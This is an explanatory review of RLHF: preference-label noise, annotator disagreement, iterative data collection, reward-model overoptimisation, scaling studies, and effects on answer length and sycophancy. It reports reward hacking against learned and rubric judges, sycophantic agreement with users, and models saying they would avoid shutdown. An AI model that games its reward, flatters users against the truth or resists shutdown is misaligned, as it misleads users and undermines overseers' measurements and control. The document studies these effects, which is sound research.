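Estimates of label noise vary widely between real datasets. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues used software that flags suspicious labels. It flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of the AI-labelled UltraFeedback, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP. SHP contains 385,000 preferences over answers written by Reddit users (*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, 2024).

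The 48% figure can't be the share of labels that are random mistakes. If it were, no reward model could predict many more than half of the labels on new pairs, yet Meta's helpfulness model for Llama 2 correctly predicted 80% of the labels in a smaller selection from SHP. Reddit votes probably follow a different pattern from the one the software predicted, but nobody relabelled the flagged pairs to check.

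### When careful annotators disagree

A minority label is not necessarily an error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people labelled each pair of answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where no one had more than a slight preference.

The researchers read samples of these pairs to find out why. Length was a factor in about 40% of them and outright errors in 14 to 24%. Formatting and vague prompts were also common causes. For example, one prompt was about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other 53, and a reasonable person could prefer either.

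Standard reward models mostly fail to capture disagreement among annotators. On HelpSteer2, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one to predict the annotators' average ratings on a five-point scale. Its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points when annotators agreed, and still by 1.34 points when some strongly preferred one answer and some strongly preferred the other.

RLHF then widens the split. Suppose 60% of people prefer the short necklace answer, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.41 in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.2, the best policy gives the short one 88% of the time. A developer who first reduces the labels to a majority vote discards the 60% figure, which makes the labels look unanimous.

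Disagreement among annotators also makes reward models look less accurate than they are. Meta's helpfulness model agreed with annotators on only 63.2% of Meta's own test pairs, slightly more than the 60 to 61% that Rane and colleagues' small reward model reached on a different test. The Meta model's accuracy was 80.7% on pairs where annotators had called one answer significantly better, and 54.7% where they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. Meta argues that the clear cases matter most for improving the assistant. Low accuracy on everyday preference pairs therefore does not by itself distinguish a demonstration's reward model from a production one.

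### Large datasets need selection

More preference data helps only if its quality holds up. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. Annotators first checked a small set, looking up facts and having code run where necessary. Language models then labelled further pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts. Each round of labelling focused on the kinds of pairs the current reward model got wrong. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, automatic checks handled the rest.

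In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting reward model. But about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, the test of whether style distorts a reward model's scores, the finished 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.5, compared with 54.0 for the earlier model.

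Adding some of the 14 million discarded pairs to the training set with their labels reversed raised the average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6, evidently because many of those pairs had been mislabeled.

Human checking accounted for most of the improvement in a single round, raising the average score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1. In a separate test, the gain depended heavily on the information and tools annotators had. Those who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. Those who also had a description of what a good answer needed improved it by 1.1, and those who had search engines and other tools as well improved it by 3.2.

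These benchmark scores only loosely predict the quality of a trained policy, but they still limit how far the law applies. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, one fixed model labelled every pair by the same standard. With unchecked labels from forty-odd public sources, the returns from more data can disappear.

### More prompts, but no better policy

The reinforcement-learning stage needs prompts but no preference labels, so its data is much cheaper to collect. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance tested whether more prompts help by adding 5 million new ones to an existing 1 million. The model did no better, and its test scores peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined.

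The reward compared each answer with a reference, which was a known solution for reasoning problems and the best of several answers from the fine-tuned model for other tasks. For about 90% of the new prompts, the answers scored above the reference. The researchers read these answers and found that many were worse than the reference and contained patterns that only raised the score. This happened more often at higher scores.

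Keeping only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts left less room for reward hacking. In a model with about 150 billion parameters, this selection raised the overall score from 34.0 to 35.1, and adding a schedule that began with code and mathematics raised it to 35.4. Together, the two changes raised the model's score in human evaluations from 64.4 to 67.6. In tests on a smaller model, keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%.

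The type of reward also affected how long training kept improving test scores. Scores improved for the whole run when rules could check the answer, and until about step 2,800 when a judge model was given a known solution. They improved until about step 2,100 when the judge had only another model's answer for comparison, or when an ordinary reward model was used.

Using only a few hundred prompts isn't enough reason to dismiss a demonstration. The prompts may cover too narrow a range of tasks, but adding millions more can also give the policy more opportunities to exploit a flaw in the reward model.

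### Why production teams collect preferences in rounds

Preference data goes out of date as the policy changes. In the earlier example with three answers, the reward model overrated answer C, which the starting policy gave only 2% of the time. If annotators compare random pairs of that policy's answers, about 4% of the pairs compare C with a different answer. Once training has raised C's share to 69%, about 43% of pairs do. New comparisons are therefore more likely to involve the mistake that training has just begun to exploit. Aouad and colleagues' proof assumes that all the pairs are chosen before any labels are seen, so it does not cover the advantage of collecting new comparisons during training.

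Llama 2 is the best-documented historical example. Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw answers from two variants of the model, and marked how strongly they preferred one. Before each new version, Meta collected comparisons of the latest models' answers to keep the reward model accurate on them. It also kept using the older data and some public datasets to train the reward model, partly to make reward hacking harder. As the models improved, a growing share of the comparisons were near-ties.

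Meta was still using the same approach a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes weekly updates to the set of models shown to annotators for the image-understanding part of Llama 3.

Collection in rounds also suits the way companies buy data. According to Lambert, a typical smaller contract costs around $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over about six weeks. Teams expect to discard more of the early batches, and hope to see the data improving their model by the fourth or fifth week. If the training software isn't ready by then, they may pay for comparisons between answers from a model they have little confidence in.

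### Overoptimisation across rounds

Fresh comparisons reduce overoptimisation but don't eliminate it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, they used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to label new answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model on the labels, and ran PPO against the proxy for 6,000 steps. They repeated most experiments with eight random seeds.

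In the first round, the gold reward fell sharply beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the fine-tuned model kept a positive gold reward even at high KL divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and every method still showed slight overoptimisation in the fourth.

Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Training on only the latest 1,000 also did much better than the first round, which used the same amount of data, so part of the benefit came from using newer comparisons rather than more of them.

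Restarting each round from the fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth, even though the reward model had improved.

This experiment is also small, and it uses simulated labels and a very weak KL penalty. Its runs have more steps than most published production runs, so the exact point of collapse would not carry over to a large assistant. But it shows how a demonstration with one round of preference data can exaggerate a problem that collecting more rounds would reduce.

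### Annotators, AI judges and users

Paid annotators can follow detailed instructions and check facts, but are expensive. Lambert puts the cost of getting the most out of human data at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and thinks companies probably waste millions on data that never reaches a final model. Developers also differ in which comparisons they keep. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that Anthropic's 2022 work left out those with only the weakest level of preference, whereas Meta kept them and trained its reward models to put a smaller gap between the two responses' scores.

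AI judges are cheap and consistent, and they do well on easy cases. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns. On those turns, an AI judge answering a yes-or-no question matched them 93% of the time. When people were divided, it matched the most common human label less often.

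However, an AI judge can label consistently and still disagree with people. *Under the Surface* (2024) trained small reward models on human or AI labels. On one dataset, the model trained on AI labels predicted 66% of new AI labels but only 34% of human ones. Judges have improved since then, but low measured noise in an AI-labelled dataset may still reflect only the judge's consistency. In the Skywork experiments, showing AI judges similar pairs that people had checked added 0.9 points over AI labelling without them.

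Users' clicks usually rate the current model's answers to real requests, so they match the policy well. Chat applications collect thumbs up or down, and sometimes show two answers and ask which is better. Some companies train on this feedback and others use it only to evaluate their models. A thumbs-up rates a single answer rather than comparing two, so it doesn't fit the Bradley-Terry formula directly, though Lambert mentions that Kahneman-Tversky Optimization can learn from single ratings. Votes on public forums are an older form of the same signal. Anthropic trained its 2022 reward models first on votes from sites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit, then on its own annotators' comparisons.

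Users rate answers without instructions and seldom check an answer before rating it. Lambert, crediting John Schulman, also asks whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the answers, since that person may favour an answer that agrees with them. A company can have different annotators write the prompts and judge the answers, but when users rate answers by clicking, the same person always does both. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew for sycophancy, included a reward based on users' thumbs up and down.

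## What larger models and more computing power add

"Scale" means at least three things in RLHF, and a small demonstration usually has less of each than a production run:

- the size of the policy;
- the size of the reward model;
- the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, which grows with the number of steps, the number of answers per prompt and the length of each answer.

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats training length, reward-model quality and scale as competing uses of a fixed amount of computing power. It includes the computing power used for scoring, because a learned judge has to process every answer the policy generates.

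### A controlled study up to 200 billion parameters

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained more than 20 models with 9, 32 or about 200 billion parameters, varying the policy, the reward model and the data separately. Their reward models learned from preference pairs for open chat, which made up about 40% of the data, and from mathematics and code answers labelled right or wrong. The main results concern the accuracy of answers, but the reward still came from a learned model that could be mistaken.

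The table shows how a larger reward model affected a 9-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO on four answers per prompt. MATH and GSM8K test mathematics, GPQA tests graduate-level science, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Training | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
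| 9B reward model | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| 32B reward model | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |

MMLU scores, which depend mostly on pretraining, fell slightly. Excluding MMLU, the average gain was 2.1 points with the smaller reward model and 3.7 with the larger one. Sampling sixteen answers per prompt instead of four raised the five-test average by another 0.7 points with the smaller reward model, but by only about 0.1 with the larger one.

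Hou and colleagues got a considerably larger improvement from these reward models with best-of-n sampling than with PPO. The policy therefore did not learn everything it could have from the reward models, and some of the limit on improvement comes from the reinforcement learning itself.

On AlignBench, a test of open-ended answers in Chinese, the smaller reward model did clearly better. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger one fitted the noise in the preference labels more closely. This is one benchmark, and the result conflicts with *Nemotron-Cascade*, where the largest reward model gave the best ArenaHard results. But AlignBench is the closest to ordinary chat of the tests Hou and colleagues used, so the gains in mathematics are weak evidence that a larger reward model makes an assistant more pleasant or useful to talk to.

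After quick early gains, more training prompts added little to scores on tests such as MATH and LiveCodeBench, although the reward rose steadily over more than 200,000 prompts. With the study's settings, one pass through that many prompts takes about 195 sampling rounds and 1,560 updates, so scores levelled off well within the range of published production runs.

Extra data was more useful for training the reward model. Hou and colleagues took 11,000 mathematics questions and varied either the number of questions or the number of solutions to each. For a given dataset size, adding questions helped more than adding solutions per question.

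### Why larger policies gained less

The study's most discouraging result is that RLHF helped a larger policy less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, RLHF raised the 9-billion-parameter policy's average on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench by 4.4 points, but the 200-billion-parameter policy's by only 1.9. Hou and colleagues call this inverse scaling. RLHF may work badly on large models, but it is also possible that the larger policy had less room to improve or that the reward model was too weak for it.

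The larger policy had fewer mistakes to correct because it started from a higher score, but this probably explains only part of its smaller gain. The smaller policy started with an average of 32.3 on the three tests, so its gain of 4.4 points removed 6.5% of its errors. The larger policy gained 1.9 points, which would have removed the same share only if it had started at about 71. Hou and colleagues do not give its starting score, but 71 would have been exceptional in 2024 for a model without long training in reasoning.

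Studies with rule-checked rewards show how much the choice of measure matters. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The error rate L fell with computing power C according to

log L = −k log C + constant,

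where k is the learning efficiency. A larger k means that each doubling of computing power removes a larger share of the remaining errors. It increased with the number of parameters N as

k = K / (1 + N₀/N),

so it approaches a limit K, and the researchers saw it flatten beyond 32 billion parameters.

By this measure, larger models learn better, which is consistent with the earlier finding even though the two sound like opposites. Suppose training cuts a smaller model's error rate from 40% to 30% and a larger model's from 20% to 14%. The larger model's error rate falls by fewer points, 6 rather than 10, but it loses a larger share of its errors, 30% rather than 25%.

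A better starting point does not always reduce the gain in points. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on human chess games and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. Models with more pretraining started higher and improved faster during reinforcement learning. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. These models had room to improve because they still had many problems left to solve, and their reward remained reliable as they improved.

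A learned reward model may become less reliable as the policy improves, because the policy's obvious mistakes disappear first, leaving those the reward model is more likely to miss. Razin and colleagues found that different starting policies did best with different reward models, so using the same reward model for every policy size can favor some sizes over others.

Hou and colleagues also tried a reward model with 200 billion parameters, and the gain still shrank as the policy grew. This makes it less likely that the reward model was simply too small for the policy. It may still have lacked examples of the stronger policy's mistakes, which extra parameters do not supply. Hou and colleagues name inaccurate reward models as a possible cause. A fairer test would retrain the reward model on each policy's own answers. Without that test, their result is better evidence about fixed reward models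 than about RLHF on large models in general.

### Varying both sizes with preferences alone

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, varied the size of both the policy and the judge that trains it in creative writing, where no rule can check an answer. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of stories ranked by Reddit votes, then used its choices to train smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote two stories for each prompt, and a smaller judge chose between them. The policy then trained on that choice with online DPO, which uses new pairs throughout the run. The main runs lasted about 460 steps and used roughly 177,000 stories, about 70% of InstructGPT's 256,000 answers.

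The researchers compared two kinds of judge, one that gave its verdict immediately and one that reasoned in writing first. They then rated the policies on the Elo scale used in chess, with the gold judge deciding each comparison. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The table gives the average rating of each run's five best snapshots.

| Policy | Judge | Immediate verdict | Reasoning first |
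|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1,467 | 1,326 |
| 4B | 8B | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 4B | 14B | 1,630 | 1,437 |
| 8B | 4B | 1,645 | 1,402 |

Using a judge larger than the policy still helped, and so did doubling the policy's size while keeping the same 4-billion-parameter judge. This does not directly contradict Hou and colleagues, because the ratings measure the policies' final quality rather than their improvement, and a larger policy probably wrote better stories to begin with.

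The benefit also depended on the kind of judge. With judges that gave immediate verdicts, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge did better than a 4-billion-parameter policy and an 8-billion-parameter judge, but the result was reversed with reasoning judges. Spending more computing power on a judge can also improve its test score while making it a worse source of reward. The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out stories at every size, yet they produced the worse policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate test, a judge trained for 250 steps, with 79.2% accuracy, produced a better policy than one trained for 300 steps, with 82.3% accuracy.

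Larger policies sometimes began to get worse earlier in training. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies reached their best gold rating near the end of the run, the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130. Gao and colleagues had found no such effect of policy size, although they measured training progress by KL divergence instead of steps.

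In one of these runs, the 4-billion-parameter policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Going by the gold ratings, stories from step 320 would beat those from step 460 about 85% of the time. The 302-point fall is much larger than the variation between neighbouring snapshots, where individual ratings could move by 100 points.

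The gold judge is a language model from the same family as the others, and it gives immediate verdicts, which may have favoured the judges that did the same. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, policies trained with immediate-verdict judges won 42, too close to half to confirm their advantage. A policy could also earn a high gold rating despite an obvious fault. In the best snapshot with a 4-billion-parameter policy and an immediate-verdict judge of the same size, 94% of the stories had the same opening line.

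### Larger models still exploit a weak reward

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether only small models exploit a weak judge. Policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters answered medical questions, and the weak judge decided which rubric items each answer satisfied. All three policies ended with similar scores from this judge. A panel of reference judges rated the larger policies higher, but the share of newly credited items that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate in all three. The panel's rating peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion policy, 200 for the 14-billion and 400 for the 32-billion, so larger policies did not consistently peak earlier.

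*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar limit. Larger models exploited flawed rewards less, but the simplest reward still made results worse on average at 32 billion parameters. A better reward improved results on average at every size, though even the largest model still did some reward hacking.

Larger reward models usually give better results, and even very small experiments show this. In their four rounds of RLHF, Wolf and colleagues got better results with reward models of 160 million parameters than with ones of 70 million. NVIDIA's comparison of models a few hundred times larger showed the same benefit, although an experiment as small as Wolf's could not have predicted how much a developer would gain.

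### A curve for rule-checked rewards

The third kind of scale is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) to study how adding more affects performance. In most of their experiments, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and no KL penalty. Every 100 steps, they measured its success rate on 1,000 problems held out from training.

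After roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, the success rate R followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of computing power C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling, the rate the model would approach with unlimited computing power. C_mid is the amount of computing power at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B measures efficiency, and a larger B makes the curve steeper.

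For the researchers' standard recipe, called ScaleRL, the fitted ceiling was 0.610, B was 1.92 and C_mid was 2,542 GPU-hours. The model therefore makes half of its possible gain in 2,542 GPU-hours, 79% in twice that, 93% in four times that and 98% in eight times that. Each of these doublings adds less than the one before, though it takes twice as many additional GPU-hours.

The largest run took 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, though on different chips. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half closely and put the ceiling at 0.645. A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, fitted to the same data predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

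A larger policy had a higher ceiling. Llama 4 Scout, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, reached a fitted ceiling of 0.710. It surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance using one sixth of the computing power for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues estimate the error in these ceilings at about 0.02, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Scout's answers also hit the length limit less often. In the smaller model, frequent cut-offs were a sign that training was about to become unstable.

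Some changes to the recipe raised the ceiling, while others mainly affected how quickly the model approached it. Allowing answers of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, but it also increased the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain (C_mid) from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours. According to the fitted curves, after 4,000 GPU-hours the short-answer run has made 70% of its possible gain and the long-answer run only 12%. A researcher who stopped there would probably choose the short-answer recipe, even though its ceiling is lower.

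This is good evidence that short experiments can mislead even when the reward has no flaws. Khatri and colleagues also offer a partial remedy, because a curve fitted early in a stable run can show which recipe will do better later. But "early" means after thousands of GPU-hours, compared with about two for the whole film-review tutorial.

### A straight line without a ceiling

Most runs stop long before anyone can see the ceiling. For this reason, Shen, Li and colleagues replaced the S-curve with the straight line that touches it at one point:

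R = R_ref + b log₁₀(C/C_ref).

Here R_ref is the success rate at a reference amount of computing power, C_ref, and each tenfold increase in computing power adds b to the success rate. The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight, so the two formulas can fit the same data almost equally well there, but they diverge as computing power increases. A line tangent to the curve at its midpoint reaches the ceiling when the curve has made 88% of its possible gain, then keeps rising. With the ScaleRL figures, the line reaches the ceiling at about 7,200 GPU-hours.

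Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two formulas on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They fitted both to the first 200 steps, where the curves were often nearly indistinguishable, and then continued training to step 350. When all the training problems were mathematical, the results stayed closer to the straight line. With 5,000 programming problems added to the 48,000 in mathematics, progress slowed and the S-curve predicted the average score better. Forecasts for mathematics tests held up well at nearly twice the original computing power, but those for programming and planning were less reliable.

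Cheng and colleagues also proved that both formulas approximate the same simplified process, in which training makes useful reasoning strategies more common. The proof covers only a limited stretch of training, so a straight line over 200 steps is not evidence against a ceiling.

Meta, a commercial developer, has reported the same pattern. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes log-linear growth on the training problems in both the single-attempt success rate and the chance of at least one success in sixteen attempts. Accuracy on unseen tasks also improved smoothly.

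More computing power can make a model more dependable without widening the range of problems it can solve. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, training often raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, training raised the single-attempt rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the 1,024-attempt rate from 34% to 51%.

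Even with a reliable reward, finding a smooth scaling law may depend on how researchers measure progress. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing agents and could predict their Elo ratings from smaller runs, but not their average scores. In one game, the best model size did not grow steadily with computing power. They argue against expecting scaling laws in every environment.

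### Why these curves do not fit preference training

In the mathematics experiments, the reward and the test both measure whether the final answer is correct, so a policy that earns more reward on new problems has solved more of them. Progress can slow as the model runs out of problems it can learn to solve, and the S-curve describes that slowing. With a learned preference reward, the score and the quality of the answers can move in opposite directions. Neither formula can describe this, because both formulas only rise as computing power increases, so long as training helps at all.

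In the story-writing run, for example, either formula, fitted up to step 320, would have forecast a similar or higher gold rating at step 460, but the actual rating was about 300 points lower. Fitting the curve to the judge's own ratings would have forecast those ratings better, but it would not have predicted the decline in the gold rating.

A learned reward such as a Bradley-Terry score also has no fixed maximum, whereas a success rate cannot exceed 100%. If the score levels off, the policy may have run out of ways to raise it and still not be writing the best answers it could.

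The formula from Gao and colleagues includes a decline, but its coefficients are specific to one reward model, and developers who collect preferences in rounds keep replacing their reward models. Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula for how ratings rise with the size of the policy and the judge, which they describe as a summary of their 16 runs, not a forecast. Meta's straight line is evidence about problems with a measurable success rate, and it gives no reason to expect a chat assistant to keep improving if its developers trained it against preferences for ten times as long.

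## How RLHF changes an assistant's style, honesty and variety

People who use an assistant mostly notice whether it does what they asked, how long its answers are, whether it agrees too easily, how sure it sounds and how often it repeats itself. Researchers have measured each of these before and after RLHF. Some of the changes depend mainly on the preference data and others on how strongly training optimizes for reward, so a small demonstration can predict some changes better than others.

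### Answers that people prefer

Lambert illustrates what post-training changes with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that Ai2 built on the same model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. RLHF was only part of Tülu 3's post-training. Lambert says fine-tuning on examples teaches a model which token comes next, whereas RLHF scores the whole answer and also shows the model what to avoid.

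People prefer answers from models trained with RLHF. In OpenAI's 2022 tests, labellers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Much of this benefit seems to come early in training, since longer runs added little for either OpenAI or NVIDIA. A fairly short run can therefore show the effect.

However, a win rate can rise because the answers are more useful or because they have more of some surface feature that raters favour, and the win rate alone doesn't show which. Length is the easiest such feature to measure.

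### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the improvement from RLHF is due to longer answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on three preference datasets: human judgements of long answers to questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack) and synthetic preferences in conversations (RLCD). They grouped the answers by length into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward had risen within each band. In a second experiment, they replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated labellers compared the answers from both experiments with those of the model before RLHF.

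| Preference data | Tokens before RLHF | Tokens after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all the extra reward came from writing more. The length formula also did about as well as the reward model on all three datasets, but simply choosing longer answers was not enough. The longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while answers from PPO with the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy lengthened its answers by adding description. The simulated labellers may also have favoured length.

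The reward model greatly exaggerated a mild preference for longer answers in the data. People had preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Its predictions were uncertain for most pairs, and the few confident ones mostly favored the longer answer, including in many pairs where people had preferred the shorter one.

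Tripling the KL penalty cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120, but the simulated labellers preferred the ordinary PPO model 55% of the time. Changing the data worked better on Stack, where Singhal and colleagues balanced the pairs so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The resulting policy averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 before RLHF, and beat the ordinary PPO model in 57% of comparisons. Balancing the pairs failed on the other datasets. It left the WebGPT reward model barely better than chance, and the RLCD reward model still strongly favoured longer answers.

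These experiments did not vary training length. In NVIDIA's experiments, later training steps mostly improved style, and a larger reward model kept answer length steadier. Huang, Xia and colleagues' length-corrected win rates show that not all gains since then come from longer answers. A small demonstration with a crude reward is therefore likely to exaggerate how much RLHF lengthens answers.

### Opinions after 0 to 1,000 RLHF steps

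Few studies vary the number of RLHF steps while keeping the rest of the training setup fixed. The best known is *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), in which Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic compared models of 810 million to 52 billion parameters after up to 1,000 steps. They used language models to write 154 sets of test questions, most with two possible answers, and recorded how often each model chose a particular answer.

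More RLHF made the models express stronger political views on gun rights and immigration. It also made them more likely to say they wanted to avoid being shut down. Perez and colleagues described these as some of the first cases in which more RLHF made a model worse.

In tests of agreement with the user, the user gives a short biography that reveals an opinion, then asks for the model's view on the subject. Larger models agreed with the user more often, but the number of RLHF steps made little difference. The large pretrained models already agreed before RLHF. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, writing that RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it.

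Within a single experiment, longer training strengthened some stated views but left sycophancy roughly unchanged. The experiment recorded only answers to test questions, so a model that picked "yes" when asked whether it would resist shutdown did not actually resist it. The training recipe also matters. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, note that the RLHF models in the sycophancy tests were trained only to be helpful. A company that also trains its assistant to be harmless, or to discuss its own shutdown in a particular way, could get the opposite trend from the same number of steps.

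Tests on later models only partly reproduced the sycophancy result. Yao and colleagues describe two early follow-ups. Google researchers found the same tendency to agree with the user in pretrained PaLM models with at least 62 billion parameters, but they also found that instruction tuning increased it. The blogger nostalgebraist ran one part of the test on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy, while some later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

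*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent open models on the opinion questions at each stage of training. The table shows how often the models took the user's side, where 50% would mean no tendency either way.

| Model | Pretrained | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
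| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

All three pretrained models already tended to agree with the user, like the much larger models in Perez and colleagues' 2022 study. Unlike in that study, later training increased this tendency by around 20 percentage points. Preference training accounts for none of the increase in SmolLM3, about a tenth in OLMo 3 and a third in Tülu 3. OLMo 3's largest increase, 11.7 points, came in the next stage, reinforcement learning that relies largely on rule-checked rewards.

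Yang and colleagues compared whole training stages, so their figures do not show what another thousand steps of preference training would do. All three recipes also used DPO or a close variant, with no separate reward model. Their rerun covered only agreement with the user, so it does not show whether recent models would follow the same trends in political views and shutdown answers.

### Preference data that rewards agreement

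Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary tasks rather than stated opinions. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. The assistants also praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and often repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem.

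To find out whether people had rewarded answers that matched the user's views, researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a model that predicted people's choices from these features. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, though people also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

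RLHF can widen even this small advantage, as in the example of the two necklace answers. If people prefer the agreeing answer 56% of the time and the two answers start out equally likely, the best policy at β = 0.2 gives the agreeing one 77% of the time.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) repeated this kind of analysis on three datasets, including HH-RLHF, using a grader that accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but many comparisons were ties, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Much of the apparent reward for flattery may therefore be a reward for agreeing with people who are right. Sharma and colleagues' analysis could not cleanly separate flattery from warranted agreement.

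Their direct test of the reward model for Claude 2 avoids this problem, because the user was always wrong. In 266 conversations built around a common misconception, the reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Human judges without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, so more labels from such judges would not fully fix the reward model.

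### More optimisation can raise or lower sycophancy

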